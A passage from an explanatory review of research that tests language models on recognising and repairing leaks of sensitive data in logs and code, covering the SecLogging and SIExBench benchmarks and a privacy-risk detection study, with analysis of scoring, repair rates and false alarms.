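Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Logging*, tested whether models recognise logging faults in particular. They searched the bug trackers of open-source projects, found 949 reports related to logging and kept 101 security issues from 63 projects. The resulting dataset, SecLogging, includes the code before and after the developers' fix. They sorted the issues into four categories and ten patterns they had derived from research papers, CWE entries and known vulnerabilities.

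The table shows the number of cases in each category and the range of scores for eight models that saw only the code.

| Category | Patterns, with number of cases | Cases | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure log storage and access | Log injection (2), publicly accessible logs (1), unsafe log level (10) | 13 | 0% to 20% |
| Sensitive information exposure | Credentials (20), configuration data (7), users' private data (11) | 38 | 31% to 87% |
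| Improper redaction or masking | Missing masking (36), faulty masking (7) | 43 | 3% to 25% |
| Error and exception messages | Exception text (5), stack traces (2) | 7 | 0% to 71% |

The only case of publicly accessible logs concerns Kafka, a messaging system whose "log" stores its messages and is not a log in the ordinary sense. The fault let users read messages before Kafka had committed them.

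The models included DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1-nano, all from 2024 or 2025, and several were small. Each model decided whether the code had a security issue and, if so, chose a category and a pattern. The researchers repeated the test after adding an explanation of the patterns, the human-written description from the bug report, or both.

Average category accuracy ranged from 12.9% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to 52.5% for DeepSeek-V3 when it was given the description of the bug. With only the code, no model scored above 41.6%.

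The models generally did best on credentials, leaving aside log injection, which has only two cases. When given only the code, they named the credentials pattern in 30% to 75% of its 20 cases. But seven of the eight models scored below 20% on the masking category, and no model identified more than one of the seven cases of faulty masking in any version of the test.

Two examples show why masking may be harder. Apache Hive, a database tool, had a function that removed confidential details from queries, but it logged each query before calling that function. To find this fault, a model has to recognise that the two calls are in the wrong order. Kafka masked passwords in its settings, but if an operator misspelled a setting's name, it logged the password in plain text. To find that fault, a model has to consider an unusual input. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models handle flaws with a visible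 marker better than missing safeguards.

The scoring is another possible explanation. A model got credit only for choosing the same category as the researchers, and the categories overlap. "Sensitive information exposure" is a reasonable description of Kafka's unmasked password, but it counts as wrong because the researchers filed that case under masking. Given only the code, GPT-4.1-nano scored 87% on sensitive information exposure and 10% on masking, as one would expect if it gave nearly every case that first label.

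A program that always chose "improper masking" would be right in about 40% of cases, close to the best model's 41.6%.

The repairs suggest that DeepSeek-V3 detected more issues than its category score indicates, because a model in this test wrote a repair only after reporting an issue. Given only the code, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right category in only 42 of 101 cases but attempted a repair in all of them. Two of the researchers judged 84 of these repairs (83%) effective. The small version of DeepSeek-R1 attempted 36 repairs, of which 27 were effective.

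SecLogging contains no safe programs, though, so a model that reported a problem in every program would appear just as good at spotting leaks. DeepSeek-V3's 101 attempts therefore don't show that it can tell a leaking program from a safe one.

Judging the repairs also involved deciding what is sensitive. In one case, a Python class printed a customer's name, address and national identity number. The developers masked every field, but a model's fix would still write the last four digits of the identity number to the log. Even so, the two fixes were 92.8% alike by the researchers' measure of textual similarity.

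Some of SecLogging's percentages are based on very few cases. In the error-message category, one case changes the result by 14 percentage points. The category totals also appear to differ between tables. One table lists 13, 38, 43 and 7 cases, while the percentages in another fit totals of 15, 39, 40 and 7. This difference is too small to explain the gap between credentials and masking.

### Repairing leaks in whole projects

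*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs by running the code. Its benchmark contains 161 exposures of sensitive information from 64 popular Python and Java projects. In one exposure, a program's startup log included the database's address, username and password.

Each case includes a bug report, the project as it was before the fix, and tests. At least one test fails on the faulty version and passes after the developers' fix. A repair succeeds only if it passes that test and doesn't break any of the project's other tests, which typically number several hundred. In 57 cases, the researchers rewrote tests that accepted only the developers' exact solution. For example, one test required exactly three asterisks in place of a password.

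The researchers tested six repair systems, including the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. They ran each with DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were released between December 2025 and July 2026. The systems received the bug report, so they didn't have to find the leak.

| Group of cases | Number | Average share repaired by the 18 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All exposures | 161 | 30.3% |
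| CWE-532 (sensitive data in logs) | 26 | 43.2% |
| CWE-359 (exposed private information) | 8 | 35.4% |
| Exposure through an error message | 6 | About 45% |

Error-message leaks (CWE-209) have no separate result, so the last row is the closest substitute. The CWE-359 row leaves out some cases that exposed private records, because each case received only one label for the kind of exposure. Across all 45 cases that exposed such records, the systems repaired 27.9% on average.

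Log leaks were easier to repair than most other exposures. The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 15 of the 26, and 20 were repaired by at least one combination. Memorised fixes probably don't explain this, because the average repair rate for log leaks was higher for bugs reported after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff among the three models, than for earlier ones (57% versus 37%).

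Newer models did slightly better overall. In the same repair system, four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, repaired 36.0% to 40.4% of the 161 cases, compared with 33.5% to 34.8% for the original three. Zhang and colleagues don't break these results down by type of leak. They chose the original three partly for their low cost, so more capable models might do better.

In 62% of failed attempts, the system produced a working change that left the data exposed. Nearly half of the failures on log leaks involved inadequate masking or a related mistake. Some repairs missed fields nested inside an object, while others changed only the log level or closed one route and left another open. In Airflow, a tool for scheduling tasks, secrets reached the log through an exception's arguments. One failed repair changed how the program masked environment variables, which did not affect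 that route.

These results make the 83% for DeepSeek-V3 look optimistic. All the models in SIExBench are newer, yet the best combination repaired only 58% of log leaks. The cases and methods both differ. Yuan and colleagues judged short pieces of code by reading them, and a reader can easily approve a repair that masks the obvious value without noticing that the program still exposes it elsewhere.

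### From recognising leaks to creating them

A recognition score is the share of existing leaks that a model notices. A model that recognises 42% of leaks doesn't necessarily leak data in 58% of the programs it writes. Leak rates can't be calculated from SecLogging or SIExBench because both contain only faulty code, and a leak rate requires a sample of ordinary programs.

If a model reviews its own work and tries to repair what it finds, the two rates are related as follows:

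leaks left = leaks written × (1 − share recognised × share of those repaired)

In an invented example, two models write 1,000 programs each. The first writes 60 programs that leak data and recognises 80% of the leaks, while the second writes 20 and recognises 40%. If they repair every leak they recognise, each is left with 12 leaking programs, even though the first model's recognition rate is twice as high. If only half of the repairs work, the first is left with 36 and the second with 16.

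If a model can point out a logged password when asked, failing to recognise the problem can't be the main reason it logs one. Failure to recognise the problem is a more likely cause when the code redacts data too late or stores a secret in a variable called `notes`. Asking for secure code in advance did not reliably reduce scanner findings, so a model that can recognise a mistake may still make it while writing code.

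The cases in these tests may also differ from the leaks that models create. Many come from established projects, where other developers had missed them in review, so they could be subtler than a password in a first draft. None of the tests in this section asked a model to review leaks in its own code. Wang and colleagues asked models to check their own programs but reported results only for MITRE's broadest classes.

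### A model as the judge

To use a model as a judge, researchers need to know how often it flags harmless programs as well as how many leaks it misses. *Potential and Problems in Detecting Privacy Risks in Source Code*, by Gurjar, Ma and colleagues at Indiana University, used 57 Python fragments that process sensitive personal data and 57 harmless ones that don't. The paper is undated and hosted by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States.

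ChatGPT 3.5 classified 50% of the fragments correctly, which is no better than guessing. Gemini scored 58% and GPT-4 scored 73%. Gemini wrongly flagged a general program for classifying and cropping images as handling financial data from receipts. Mistral 7B, a small model, reached 92% after training on part of the collection. The researchers don't say whether they prevented fragments from the same project from appearing in both the training and test sets, so some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the projects.

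A model could score perfectly on this test and still be a poor judge of leaks. The clinic's leaking handler and the corrected version both process symptoms, so "sensitive" is the right answer for both.

As with scanners, false alarms matter more when leaks are rare. The earlier study by Ma and colleagues reported that ChatGPT 4.0 missed 23 of 57 sensitive fragments, apparently the same 57. If GPT-4's 73% comes from the same run, it also raised about eight false alarms on the 57 harmless fragments, so about 81% of its alerts were correct. At the same error rates, if 60 of 1,000 programs were sensitive, it would raise about 36 correct alerts and 132 false ones, so only 21% of its alerts would be correct.

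Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with a much newer model when they built SIExBench. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each of 28,574 bug reports, along with its fix, to find exposures of sensitive information. The model flagged 940 reports at least once, and human reviewers confirmed 210 of these (22%).

| Times flagged | Reports | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 313 | 177 (57%) |
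| Two | 186 | 22 (12%) |
| One | 441 | 11 (2%) |

The reviewers also read 600 of the 27,634 reports that the model had never flagged, and found one real exposure. At that rate, the model would have missed about 46 exposures in total and found about 82% of all real exposures. The 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 45% to 96% because the estimate is based on a single miss.

If the researchers had trusted every flag, they would have estimated that 3.3% of the reports described an exposure, but the true share was probably about 0.9%. Counting only the reports flagged all three times would have given 1.1%, but 136 of those 313 reports were false alarms, and the count would have missed at least 33 real exposures. The model's task was also easier than judging generated code, because each report described a problem that someone had already noticed.
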